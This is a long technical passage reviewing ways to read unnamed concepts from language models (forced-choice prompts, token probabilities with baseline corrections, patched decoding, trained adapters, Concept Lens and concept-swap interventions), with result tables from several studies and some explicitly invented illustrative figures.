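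On 16,000 Chinese pairs, the conventional method did better than asking in five of the six models. The results therefore don't support a simple rule that asking works better in larger models.

Ide and colleagues also improved the probability method. They placed the statement "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence and measured the probability of the whole text. Accuracy was higher than with the sentence alone for every model in both languages. For the base version of Llama 3 in English, it rose from 79.6% to 84.4%. This template and the Yes/No question did well on different grammatical phenomena. Combining them by majority vote gave Qwen2 an accuracy of 90.2% in English, slightly above the human score of 88.6%.

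More recent studies also find cases where asking does better. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) reports that forced-choice questions can outperform sentence probabilities in larger models, by a wide margin for Gemma 4. A correct sentence can have a low probability because it is written in a style the model would rarely produce. Once a model has learned to handle the question, its answer depends less on the sentence's style. Style could affect a concept readout in the same way if "The name of this animal is the" is an unlikely way to continue a story about a spider.

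*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested scalar inferences, such as the step from "some" to "not all". Measuring probabilities directly gave lower accuracy than asking the models questions in nearly all models and settings, and in several cases the correlation between the two methods' accuracy scores was near zero or negative. But the study defined accuracy as the proportion of "true" responses, so a general tendency to answer "true" could also have raised the scores for questions.

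Answers and probabilities may disagree because they draw on partly different knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no evidence of introspection, even when a prompt asked the model which of two sentences it was more likely to produce. *Prompts and probabilities* suggests that capable models' answers reflect different knowledge of language from what the models use to generate text. If so, a mismatch doesn't mean that either measure has failed, and researchers need both.

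Some researchers still prefer probabilities because of Hu and Levy's 2023 result, which *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) cites as its reason for using token probabilities instead of prompts. The later evidence makes this a weak reason unless researchers check that the result holds for their own models and task. They also can't always measure probabilities, because some companies don't give outsiders access to them. OpenAI removed the option to obtain arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

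### Two ways of asking, compared with hidden states

The studies so far scored each method against a correct answer or another output. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) instead compared models' hidden states with their responses to two ways of asking. The study covered 5,000 common English nouns and eight instruction-trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with more than 17.5 million responses.

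In forced choice, the model saw one noun and 16 candidates, and chose the two candidates most closely related to the noun. Each noun had 313 trials, which together included every other noun in the vocabulary as a candidate. In free association, the model saw only the noun and produced five related words, and it did this 126 times per noun. Both tasks yielded a little over 600 usable responses per noun. Two nouns counted as similar if they led to similar responses, as "cat" and "dog" might if both led to "fur" and "pet".

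The researchers then took the hidden states for each noun at every layer after the initial embeddings, and calculated the similarity between the states for each pair of nouns. They correlated the two sets of similarities over 500,000 pairs. They did this with the nouns in four kinds of context. The table gives the mean correlations across models and layers.

| Where the noun appeared | Forced choice | Free association |
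|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary sentences, averaged | 0.346 | 0.140 |
| "What is the meaning of the word …?" | 0.432 | 0.178 |
| Instructions for one of the two tasks | 0.460–0.463 | 0.196–0.199 |

Forced choice matched the hidden states better than free association did in every context. The highest correlation at any single layer was 0.63 for forced choice and 0.29 for free association. The match was best in the middle layers with task instructions or the question about meaning, and in later layers with ordinary sentences.

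Forced choice had a much smaller advantage for close neighbours. Each noun's five nearest neighbours in the responses overlapped with its five nearest in the hidden states by 19.7% for forced choice and 18.1% for free association. With 200 neighbours, the overlap for forced choice rose to 28.5%, while the overlap for free association never exceeded 18.1%. Close neighbours matter for concept readouts because an experimenter usually wants to distinguish similar concepts, such as a spider and a scorpion.

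Forced choice compares every noun with every other noun, so it also records weak relationships. Free association mostly records the strongest ones, and many pairs of nouns share no responses. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference in results to these gaps in the data, so it does not show that free association is harder for the models. They also note that the choice of candidates can affect the forced-choice results, and that correlations cannot establish that the hidden states caused the responses.

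The study also did not use log-probabilities, because it aimed to find out how much a researcher can learn from responses alone. Its results therefore support using constrained answers rather than free ones, but they don't show that measuring probabilities is better than asking questions. Even the forced-choice responses added little information specific to each model. The similarities in a model's hidden states matched the average from the other seven models far better than they matched its own forced-choice responses. The mean correlation with that average was 0.573 for ordinary sentences and about 0.8 in the other contexts. When the researchers predicted hidden-state similarities for new nouns from this average and two older language models, adding forced choice raised the explained share of the variation by only about two percentage points, and adding free association raised it by 0.2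 points.

### Names that share, split or lose probability

Even if probabilities avoid the demands of a question, the model assigns them to words rather than concepts. Suppose a text describes a puma without naming it, and the model gives "puma" a probability of 0.22, "cougar" 0.20, "mountain lion" 0.18 and "lynx" 0.25. The most probable name is "lynx", although the three names for the puma add up to 0.60. An experimenter can add the probabilities of synonyms before taking the logarithm, but has to decide whether to include terms such as "big cat", which fits the puma but also fits other animals.

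The reverse problem occurs when one word has two meanings. The probability of "bat", for example, does not distinguish the animal from the sports equipment. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) studied sentences in which "he" could refer to either John or Bill. The probability of "he" is the same for both readings, so the researchers had to ask the model who "he" referred to.

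Long names are also at a disadvantage, because each extra token can only lower the summed log-probability. In the earlier example, "silkworm" scored −3.61 over two tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −1.81, but the ending, which was almost certain after "silk", inflates this average. Ide and colleagues also tried a milder correction, which divides the sum by $((5+n)/6)^{0.8}$ for $n$ tokens and gives "silkworm" a score of −3.19.

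For whole sentences, averaging lowered accuracy for every model in both languages, in one case from 86.8% to 75.9%. The milder formula also lowered it for every model, but by much less, to 84.3% in the same case. When the sentences were placed in the template, the uncorrected score favoured shorter sentences and the milder formula favoured longer ones. The "Yes" probability was much less sensitive to length, since the measured word is the same for every sentence. Hu and Frank averaged over tokens for the money problems, where the answers differed in length, and used plain sums for the number puzzles.

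### Subtracting a neutral baseline

Common words start ahead of rare ones, because they are more probable in almost any text. To correct for this, an experimenter can measure the name again after a neutral text $c_0$, which carries no information about the concept, and subtract the result:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(\text{name} \mid c) - \log P(\text{name} \mid c_0).$$

Suppose a text says only that an animal spent the night drawing out a fine thread. The neutral text is "The next word is the". The figures in this example are invented.

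| Name | After the text | After the neutral text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | −2 | −9 | 7 |
| silkworm | −5 | −14 | 9 |

Without the correction, "spider" ranks first, since a difference of 3 in natural logarithms makes it about 20 times as probable as "silkworm". With the correction, "silkworm" ranks first, because the text made it about 8,100 times as probable as before and "spider" about 1,100 times. Schiekiera and colleagues similarly corrected their response counts by giving less weight to responses that were common for all nouns. An experimenter can also correct patched decoding, using the output of the same decoding prompt without a patch.

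The subtraction also partly corrects for length. If "worm" is almost certain after "silk" in both texts, its contribution nearly cancels. The subtraction does not account for synonyms, so an experimenter still has to add up their probabilities within each text before subtracting.

The uncorrected score ranks names by their probability after the model reads the text, and the gain ranks them by how much the text raised that probability from its starting value. The starting value reflects how frequent the word is, but it can also reflect reasonable expectations about the world. If texts about thread are more often about spiders than silkworms, a model should start with a higher probability for spiders, and a correction that removes the whole starting value may remove part of the concept the model has formed.

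The choice of neutral text also affects the ranking. "The next word is the" does not mention animals, so the gains of 7 and 9 include the effect of the cue "The name of this animal is the". If the experimenter uses this cue alone as the neutral text, the baselines might be −6 for "spider" and −8 for "silkworm". The gains would then be 4 and 3, and "spider" would rank first again. This baseline is better for measuring the effect of the text about thread, because the cue is the same in both measurements.

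The uncorrected score is probably the better choice for predicting how many legs the model will give the animal, since the model's prior can influence that answer too. The experimenter should use the gain over the cue alone to find out what the model took from the text. The experimenter should choose the score and the neutral text before looking at the results, because with these figures either animal can score higher, depending on those choices.

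## The case for decoding the hidden state directly

Asking a model about a concept and measuring its probabilities both rely on its output, but a model can use a concept in its computation without ever expressing it. For example, Llama 3.1 8B completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", without mentioning Plato. The probability of "Plato" reveals little here, because the model is about to name a city. An experimenter could ask who wrote *The Republic*, but the question itself might cause the model to form the concept of Plato. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to ask whether the model represented Plato before it answered or connected the book directly with the city.

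Supporters of patched decoding would look for Plato in the hidden states. Their method doesn't require a list of candidates, as forced choice and target log-probability do, or labelled examples, as training a probe does. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from hidden states, and it can return only the classes in its training data. The logit lens returns single tokens. Patched decoding could return "ancient Greek philosopher who taught Aristotle", which identifies Plato even if the experimenter had never thought of him.

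### The Patchscopes experiments

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested the repetition prompt ("cat->cat; 135->135; …") on a task with a known answer. They took a hidden state from an intermediate layer and tried to recover the token that the model would rank first after its final layer, using 2,000 texts and four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upwards, the repetition prompt recovered this token more often than the logit lens did in every model, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. It also did better than the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer. In the first ten layers, all the methods did badly. Changing the words in the repetition prompt made little difference in LLaMA2, especially in the upper layers.

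This experiment recovers what the model is about to write, but a concept readout often has to recover something else. The second experiment comes closer to that. In one task, the researchers took the hidden state at "States" from a passage that mentions the United States and used it to replace the state at "x" in "The largest city in x". They then checked whether GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, generated "New York City" within 20 tokens. For comparison, they trained a probe at each layer to predict the city from the same states. There were twelve tasks, with 1,453 examples in total. Patched decoding was significantly more accurate on six tasks, and the probe was significantly more accurate on one. The table gives the mean accuracy across layers for these seven.

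| Attribute | Probe | Patched decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Food from a country | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Task done with a tool | 10.1% | 48.1% |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5% | 71.0% |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| General category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The comparison favoured patched decoding. Its answer counted as correct if it appeared after a patch into any layer of the decoding prompt, whereas the probe was allowed only one answer. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, and the probe could return only answers from its training portion. Since most chief executives run one company, many of the correct names were probably missing from that portion. A supporter of patched decoding could fairly reply that researchers studying an unfamiliar concept will also have few labelled examples.

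The researchers kept only examples where GPT-J could already produce the attribute when asked in the usual way, so a state that identified only the country would have been enough.

### How the result changes with the layer

In another experiment on Vicuna 13B, the researchers patched the state from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into the description prompt, which begins with "Syria: Country in the Middle East". From layers 1 and 2, the model generated "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes Wales. From layer 5, it described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and from layer 6 it described Diana. These readings differ because the state gradually incorporates more of the name. Across 400 people, places and other subjects, the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's during the first five layers and then slowly less so. Part of the later decline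 may come from the prompt's placeholder. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna described a socialite from layers 5 and 6 but generated "Placeholder for a variable or concept" from layer 7.

The attribute experiment also showed a decline when the states came from late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to the way developers train language models. In the earlier text about the spider, "had" follows "webs". The model uses the final state at "webs" to predict the next token, so that state has to give "had" a high score. The late layers therefore turn a state that describes an animal into one that predicts a verb. The concept may still be there, but in a form that the decoding prompt can't use. Nearly all the cases where the probe did better came from these late layers, which suggests that the information had not simply disappeared.

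The decline doesn't occur in every setting. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) put the hidden state into a user's message and began the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". In one test, the source prompt described events in a simple text-based game, and the decoding prompt offered two possible conditions for an object. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat chose the right one about 60% to 80% of the time, and was more accurate when the hidden state came from a later layer. It did about as well as a probe trained on 100 examples. The studies used different models, prompts and decoding layers, so an experimenter can't assume the best layer in one study will work in another.

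Chen and colleagues also found that smaller models often chose neither option. This happened in 27% of responses from the 7B model, 18% from the 13B model and 4% from the 70B model. Without these responses, the three models had similar accuracy. Patched decoding therefore has task demands too, because the decoding model has to follow instructions.

### Fluent text that does not describe the state

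The most serious objection is that the decoding model can write a fluent description of almost any vector, whether or not the description is right. Pepper and colleagues took a vector that represents event handlers, pieces of code that run when something happens, and patched it into a model at three strengths. The model described it as "a small hill or mound of earth" at the first strength, a device that detects and reports events at the second, and a formal meeting at the third. Only the second description comes near the meaning, but an experimenter couldn't tell from the wording that the other two are wrong.

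Chen and colleagues proposed a check for individual words. Suppose a patched state leads to "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The state may contain all of this, or only the mountain, with the model adding the rest out of habit. For each token $t_i$ in the description, they compare its probability with and without the patched state $h$:

$$\text{relevance}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

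Here $I$ is the decoding prompt and $t_{<i}$ stands for the words already generated. In an invented example, "Mount" has a probability of 0.60 with the patch and 0.01 without it, so its relevance is 0.59, while "tourist" has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28, so its relevance is 0.02. The high score shows that "Mount" depended on the state, but the low score is harder to interpret, because the state could contain something about tourism even if the earlier words already made "tourist" likely.

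### What training adds

Another response is to train the function $f$ that converts the hidden state before it enters the decoding prompt. Pepper and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained a small adapter,

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the vector and $b$ is a fixed vector that the adapter adds to every state. For an 8B model, this means training only 4,097 numbers. The training data were vectors with known descriptions. Some came from 49,637 Wikipedia topics, where the researchers took the state after "Tell me about [topic]" and subtracted the average over topics. Others came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states down into many separate features, together with automatically written labels for these features.

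With a trained full matrix in place of $\alpha$, the model's description of a new topic was closest to the correct topic in 82.9% of cases, compared with 0.04% without training.

On the sparse-autoencoder features, however, about 85% of the total improvement came from $b$, which is the same for every state and so can't carry information about a particular concept. Adjusting the strength alone reduced the loss for predicting the labels from 4.83 to 4.54. Adding $b$ reduced it to 1.79, and the best adapter reached 1.62.

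Part of what $b$ supplies is style, so the 85% figure doesn't mean that 85% of a description's content comes from $b$. When the researchers trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, the model wrote in capitals but still described the right concept. But $b$ also acts as a prior. When the researchers gave the adapter a vector of zeros, the model produced generic descriptions like those in the training data. An experimenter can use this output as the adapter's neutral baseline.

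Larger adapters can bring in more from their training data. Pepper and colleagues tested descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features by having a model write texts to match each description and checking whether the feature became active. On one set of features, the full-matrix adapter trained on Wikipedia topics succeeded for 22.1% of texts, compared with 30.1% without training and 39.3% for the small adapter trained on the same topics. Training can also correct errors in the labels. In a 70B model, an adapter trained on feature labels scored 69.7%, while the labels themselves scored 60.4%, even when paraphrases gave them more chances to succeed.

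The researchers then chose 500 questions like the one about Plato. Llama 3.1 8B could answer each of them without writing out any reasoning, and could name the missing link when asked. The name appeared in the decoded descriptions for 91.0% of the questions with the trained adapter and 56.4% without training. Probes trained on hidden states reached 85.6%. However, the researchers generated ten descriptions at every layer and token, and counted a single mention as success. On questions where both versions of patched decoding succeeded, the name appeared in 4.3% of the descriptions produced with the trained adapter and 0.4% of those produced without training. The researchers knew which name to look for, but someone who didn't would have to pick it out from a very large number of descriptions that don't mention it.

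Karvonen, Chua and colleagues went further in *Activation Oracles* (2025), training whole language models to answer questions about hidden states. An experimenter could ask such a model which animal a state represents, or whether the state came from a joke. Training on more varied tasks consistently improved the results. A small oracle that Pepper and colleagues trained on their Wikipedia topics identified 81.6% of them, about the same as their full-matrix adapter.

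The two approaches differ in how much the training can introduce. The small adapter can only rescale and shift a vector, whereas training an oracle changes the weights of the model that interprets the state. As *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes, an oracle may therefore reconstruct the surrounding text from the state and answer from that text. Given the state at "webs", it could recover "The animal that spins webs" and work out "spider" itself. Its answer would be correct even if the original model had never formed the concept.

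### Separating the name from the test

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduces Concept Lens, a method that generates possible names for a concept and then tests each one against the hidden state. In one example, the model must name the boundary around "an object that has gravity strong enough to trap light". The answer is "event horizon", and the concept left unnamed in the prompt is a black hole.

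The researchers begin with the Jacobian lens, which ranks "black" eighth for a state in layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. The lens scores only single tokens, so it can't rank "black hole". The researchers therefore take tokens from various parts of the ranking as possible first tokens and have the model complete each one with the original prompt in its context. One completion is "black hole".

They then derive a vector for each candidate $C$. They place the name in a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and continues with "The capital of France is Paris." This sentence is the same for every candidate, so any differences between the hidden states at its tokens come from the candidate. From each state $h_t(C)$, they subtract the background average $\mu_t$ for that position, and then combine the results:

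$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\left(h_t(C) - \mu_t\right).$$

The researchers set the weights $\alpha_t$ using 300 single-token words, for which the Jacobian lens already provides vectors. To test the method, they split each of 500 other single-token words in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". The derived vector matched the whole word's lens vector better than it matched any of the other 499 words' lens vectors in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Using the fragments' vectors instead succeeded in at most 66.8% of cases.

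Finally, they compare each candidate's vector with the original hidden state $h$. In simplified form, the ranking depends on

$$\cos\left(N(Jv_C),\, N(Jh)\right),$$

where $J$ is the lens matrix that converts a state to the format of the final layer and $N$ is the model's final normalisation. The cosine is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Complete names such as "black hole" compete with every single token in the vocabulary.

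The model could propose "black hole" simply by reading the prompt, or propose a wrong name because of familiar associations. The designers answer this objection about fluent text by scoring each name without using the probability of generating it. On fixed lists that contained the correct concept, this score put it in the top ten more often than the model's own generation probabilities did, in all five models tested. The designers also kept the candidates and their vectors fixed and replaced only the hidden state with one from another prompt. The ranking then shifted towards the other prompt's concept, which is good evidence that the score depends on the state.

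The method can also find differences that don't appear in the output. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one of which contained a contradiction. Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory version and "youngest person" highly for the other. The researchers selected this single example, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

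### Naming and choosing from the same state

The main test used 2,400 incomplete sentences like the one about the black hole. In each, the model had to infer an unnamed concept of two to four tokens and then supply one of its properties. A readout succeeded if the concept reached the top ten in any middle layer within a range the researchers had fixed in advance. They ran the test twice, once requiring the method to propose the concept itself and once adding the concept to the candidates. They repeated both versions with the R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens that works better in early layers.

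| Model | Jacobian lens, proposed | Jacobian lens, supplied | R-lens, proposed | R-lens, supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 91.9% | 61.9% | 95.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.4% | 90.9% | 52.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.5% | 98.8% | 55.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23.1% | 80.2% | 40.3% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.5% | 83.3% | 61.8% | 81.8% |

The correct concept ranked in the top ten in 23.1% to 61.9% of cases when the method had to propose it, and in 80.2% to 98.8% when the researchers supplied it. The hidden states and the scoring rule were the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from finding the name. With the Jacobian lens in Llama 3.1 8B, the method proposed the correct concept for 49.2% of the sentences and ranked it in the top ten for 44.3%, so the scoring succeeded for about nine in ten of the correct concepts proposed. The first token was the hardest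 part of the name to find, since the models completed 89.9% of the names correctly when given that token and the sentence.

Free naming and a choice from a list can therefore give different results for the same state. If patched decoding fails to produce "black hole" but the concept scores highly when it is offered as an option, the failure is only weak evidence that the state lacks the concept. An experimenter who compares patched decoding with forced choice should expect some disagreement for this reason alone.

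The figures for supplied concepts are also high partly because the criterion is lenient. A concept has to reach the top ten in only one of 26 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, or one of 42 in the 70B model. A random ranking would succeed less than 0.4% of the time, so luck can't explain the results, but a related wrong concept might also reach the top ten. The researchers acknowledge that a model may complete a sentence without representing the intended concept, in which case ranking that concept low would be correct.

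Reading the hidden state avoids the demands of asking for a name, but the wording of the source prompt still influences which concept the model forms. The researchers rewrote 1,518 of the sentences in three ways, each ending with "Please provide only the answer:". With the Jacobian lens, the concept reached the top ten in 43.0% to 56.3% of cases in Gemma, depending on the wording, but only 0.3% to 4.2% in Qwen3 14B. The researchers suggest that Qwen may not consistently form the concept with these prompts.

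### Replacing one concept with another

The researchers also tested whether the derived vectors could change a model's answers. Each pair of sentences asked for the same property of two different concepts. The researchers ran the model on one sentence, removed its concept's vector from the hidden states and added the other concept's. A successful swap should produce the other concept's answer, as in the exchange of "spider" for "ant". The table shows how often each answer was among the ten most probable next tokens. In a clean swap, the new answer was among them and the original was not. The ranges cover the five models and, except for the random direction, both lenses.

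| Change to the hidden states | New answer in top ten | Original answer still in top ten | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one concept and add the other | 27.6–60.9% | 3.8–31.8% | 15.7–59.4% |
| Add the other concept only | 20.1–58.3% | 8.3–48.7% | 6.8–54.9% |
| Remove the original concept only | 3.7–5.4% | 29.6–43.2% | 0.9–1.7% |
| Add a random direction | 1.7–4.8% | 89.6–97.4% | 0.8–1.6% |

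The derived vectors changed the answers in the predicted direction far more often than random vectors of the same size did, so they carry specific information that the model can use. This is weaker evidence that the model was using the original concept before the change. Adding a strong vector for another concept might produce that concept's answer whether or not the model was using the original one, and in Llama 3.3 70B, addition alone worked almost as well as the full replacement. The removal results are more direct evidence, because the original answer dropped out of the top ten in more than half of the trials. But the random control only added vectors, so removing any component of similar size might also have disrupted the answer.

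The researchers swapped the concepts they intended each sentence to imply, whether or not Concept Lens had ranked them highly. The overall success rate therefore doesn't show that a high rank in a given sentence predicts a successful swap. An experimenter could test that by checking whether the answers changed more often for sentences where the concept reached the top ten than for those where it didn't.

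## The case for making downstream answers the test

A readout can find a concept in a hidden state even if the model never uses it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes such a concept as merely appearing on a "display board". On one view, a model represents a concept only if the concept affects what the model does next, so a readout of "spider" is correct only if it predicts the model's answers to questions about spiders.

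A more moderate version treats use as the best evidence of representation rather than its definition. When a readout fails to predict the model's answer, the strict definition implies that the readout is wrong, but the moderate version allows that the answer may be at fault, so the experimenter has to find out why they conflict. Both versions need questions whose answers show which concept the model used.

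### Writing the questions

Suppose a text describes a journey through a country whose flag shows a single red maple leaf, so the known concept is Canada. The experimenter first lists other concepts that the model could plausibly have formed instead, then looks for questions whose answers would depend on which concept the model formed.

| Question | Canada | United States | Australia | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
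| What is the currency called? | Dollar | Dollar | Dollar | Peso |
| Is it in the northern or southern hemisphere? | Northern | Northern | Southern | Northern |
| Is the head of state a monarch? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| What is the capital? | Ottawa | Washington | Canberra | Mexico City |

The currency question alone rules out only Mexico. The first three questions together separate Canada from every rival, but only the monarchy question separates it from the United States. A model that had formed the concept of Canada but got that question wrong would look as if it had formed the concept of the United States. With the capital question included, every rival differs from Canada on at least two questions. A single mistake then produces a set of answers that matches no country in the table, so the experimenter can see that something went wrong.

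The model must not be able to guess the answers from the questions alone. The experimenter can ask the same questions without the text and see how often the model still answers "dollar" or "northern". The experimenter can also change only one detail of the text, such as replacing the maple leaf with a green cedar tree. The answers should then change to those for Lebanon.

These checks don't exclude a learned shortcut, because the model may have read about the maple leaf flag and Ottawa together so often that it connects them directly. To avoid this, the text can introduce an arbitrary rule, for example that Canadian travellers in a game wear green hats and Australian travellers wear blue ones. No earlier text can have linked the maple leaf to a green hat. But the rule names the candidate countries, which gives the model the same help as a forced-choice list.

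Finally, the experimenter should ask each question with the concept named, as in "What is the capital of Canada?" If the model gets this wrong, the experimenter can't tell from its answer after the text whether it had formed the concept.

### Comparing a readout with the answers

Suppose an experimenter writes 100 texts of this kind about various countries, reads the concept by patched decoding and asks four questions about each text. The answer for a text counts as right if all four replies fit the known concept. The counts in this example are invented.

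| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout right | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Readout wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The model answered correctly for 77% of the texts where the readout was right (54 of 70) and for 40% of those where it was wrong (12 of 30). The readout therefore predicts the answers to some extent.

In the 54 cases where both are right, the model probably formed the concept and used it, though it could have formed the concept but answered through a shortcut, such as a direct link between the flag and the capital.

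The strict view is about the 16 cases with a right readout and a wrong answer, since the model may have represented the country without using it. But there are less interesting explanations. The model may not know the capital, may have misunderstood the question, or may have formed only a vague idea of the country that the decoding prompt turned into a name. The questions that name the country can identify cases where the model doesn't know the capital.

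A shortcut can also produce a right answer with a wrong readout, which occurs 12 times. Or the readout may have missed the concept because it was taken from the wrong place in the model. Braun and colleagues read the hidden state just before the answer in Show-o2, one of their image-and-text models. Pictures drawn from layer 24 showed the unnamed object for 11 of 15 questions, while pictures from layer 27 showed it for none. The model answered all 15 correctly, so it may no longer have needed the object by layer 27.

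Suppose that in 11 of the 18 cases where both are wrong, the text is about Canada, the readout gives "Australia" and all four answers fit Australia. The model got the country wrong, but the readout correctly identified the concept the model formed. An experimenter who wants to know what the model represents should therefore compare each answer with the one the readout implies. By that measure, the readout is right about the model in 65 cases instead of 54.

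### Replacing a concept and asking several questions

Easy texts could produce the same table by making both the readout and the answers more accurate. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a concept by replacing the concept inside the model and leaving the prompt unchanged. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* did this to find out whether Claude used "spider" to work out the number of legs.

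The Jacobian lens provides a vector for each word, here $v_s$ for "spider" and $v_t$ for "ant". The researchers calculated how much of each vector the hidden state $h$ contained, which gives two coordinates, $c_s$ and $c_t$. They then exchanged the coordinates:

$$h' = h + (c_t - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_t)\,v_t.$$

If the coordinates were 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", swapping them would subtract four units of the spider vector and add four of the ant vector. Everything outside these two directions would stay the same.

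The researchers repeated this with 50 questions that each depended on an unnamed concept, choosing the replacement concept at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers found that swapping the unnamed concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, such as "8" for "6". This is good evidence that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer. If the vector for "spider" contained some of the answer "8", and the swap changed the answer that way rather than through the concept, both kinds of swap should have worked at the same depth.

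A stronger test is to make one replacement and ask several questions. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to the correct ones for China. They then tried countries, months, animals and number words, with four types of question for each category. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement.

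The failures were mostly cases where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly before the exchange. Results were best for countries, which had the strongest readings, and poor for number words, which had the weakest. As the downstream view predicts, stronger readings went with larger effects on the answer, but part of this relationship follows from the arithmetic of the exchange. If the two coordinates are 1.5 and 1, exchanging them moves the state by only half a unit along each vector, which can hardly change the answer whether or not the model uses the concept.

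### How much of a concept a readout captures

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* applied a similar test to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. The researchers gave the model a picture of the Canadian flag and swapped the lens directions for the words "Canada" and "Australia". The model now answered "Australia" when asked which country the flag represented, but still answered "Ottawa" when asked for the capital.

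They then used 25 directions for each country instead of one, chosen to reproduce what was distinctive about the hidden state. The set for Canada included the directions for "Canadian" and "maple". They replaced the part of the state along these directions with the corresponding part from a run with the Australian flag, instead of exchanging coordinates. The model's answer for the capital changed to "Canberra".

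In the full experiment, with 50 flags, this kind of replacement changed nearly every answer to the naming question, even with a single direction per country. Replacing about eight directions per country, for alternative names and spellings, changed fewer than half of the answers about the capital, but replacing five directions chosen from the hidden state changed nearly all of them. An experimenter who had asked only for the country's name would have concluded that the name's direction was enough.

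The researchers also tested one set of directions on seven questions, using 51 pairs of countries. When they replaced Ireland with Tunisia, the capital changed from "Dublin" to "Tunis" and the currency code from "EUR" to "TND". Of the six answers other than the country's name, four became correct for Tunisia, but the internet domain and the calling code did not. Across all pairs, calling codes remained the least reliable, even with the largest set of directions. Replacing the whole hidden state gave the right answer to every question, so the model could produce the codes, and the chosen directions must have left out something needed to retrieve them.

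The replacement may also transfer the answer, because the inserted part came from a run in which the model was about to answer the same question about the other country. The researchers excluded the words for the answers when they chose the directions, but the remaining directions can still overlap with those for the answers. The comparison of depths in the Claude experiment addresses this problem more directly.

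Replacing a component shows that it can change an answer, but not that the original answer needed it. The researchers tested both by comparing each flag with a plain grey image. They first put the country's component from the flag run into the grey run, to see whether the model could name the capital. They then did the reverse, replacing that component in the flag run with the one from the grey run, to see whether the model lost the answer. With 35 directions, the first change recovered about 85% of the answers. But the component passed both tests in only 15% of cases, because the model could usually still name the capital after the second change.

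The model could do without most of these components, but it seems too strict to conclude that they don't represent the country, since the model may hold the same information in several places. The study also compared nine models from three families, and within each family the larger models depended less on the selected component. A test based only on removing a concept would therefore tend to underestimate what larger models represent.

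### A concept that matters for some questions only

Whether the model uses a concept can also depend on the question. In *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude read short passages in Spanish that never named the language. The word "Spanish" appeared in the internal readouts about equally often across four tasks. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | After the exchange |
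|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" became "French" |
| Answer a question that depends on the language | A famous author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and "Hola" became "Bonjour" |
| Continue the passage | The model continued in fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | The model still noticed an inserted French sentence |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. The readout was equally correct in all four tasks, but the model used what the readout identified in only two. The model needs information about the language to continue in Spanish, so it must also hold that information in another form. An experimenter would have rejected the readout after testing it only on continuing the text, but accepted it after asking about authors.

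The same study found a case where the model used information that the readout missed. Claude continued passages with a fixed line width and broke the lines at about the right place. The lens showed no numbers while it did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, it changed the answer from "F" to "S". In the two-by-two table, the line-break task counts as a failed readout with correct behaviour, but a lucky guess would be a poor explanation. The model tracked the width in a form that the lens does not detect.

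The position of the readout also matters. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* cites an experiment by Zahedi and colleagues on questions that require getting from a city to its state or country, and then to the capital. They could read the unnamed state or country both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but replacing it at the city's name changed the answer more often. A readout can find the right concept at a point where that concept has less influence on the answer.

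### An order that exists only in the prompt

A model is much less likely to answer with a learned shortcut if the correct answer depends on a rule it has never seen. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models new orders for the days of the week and the months. For example, a prompt might state that the only valid order is Wednesday, Monday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday, Sunday, Thursday, and then back to Wednesday. The day after Monday is then Saturday instead of the usual Tuesday.

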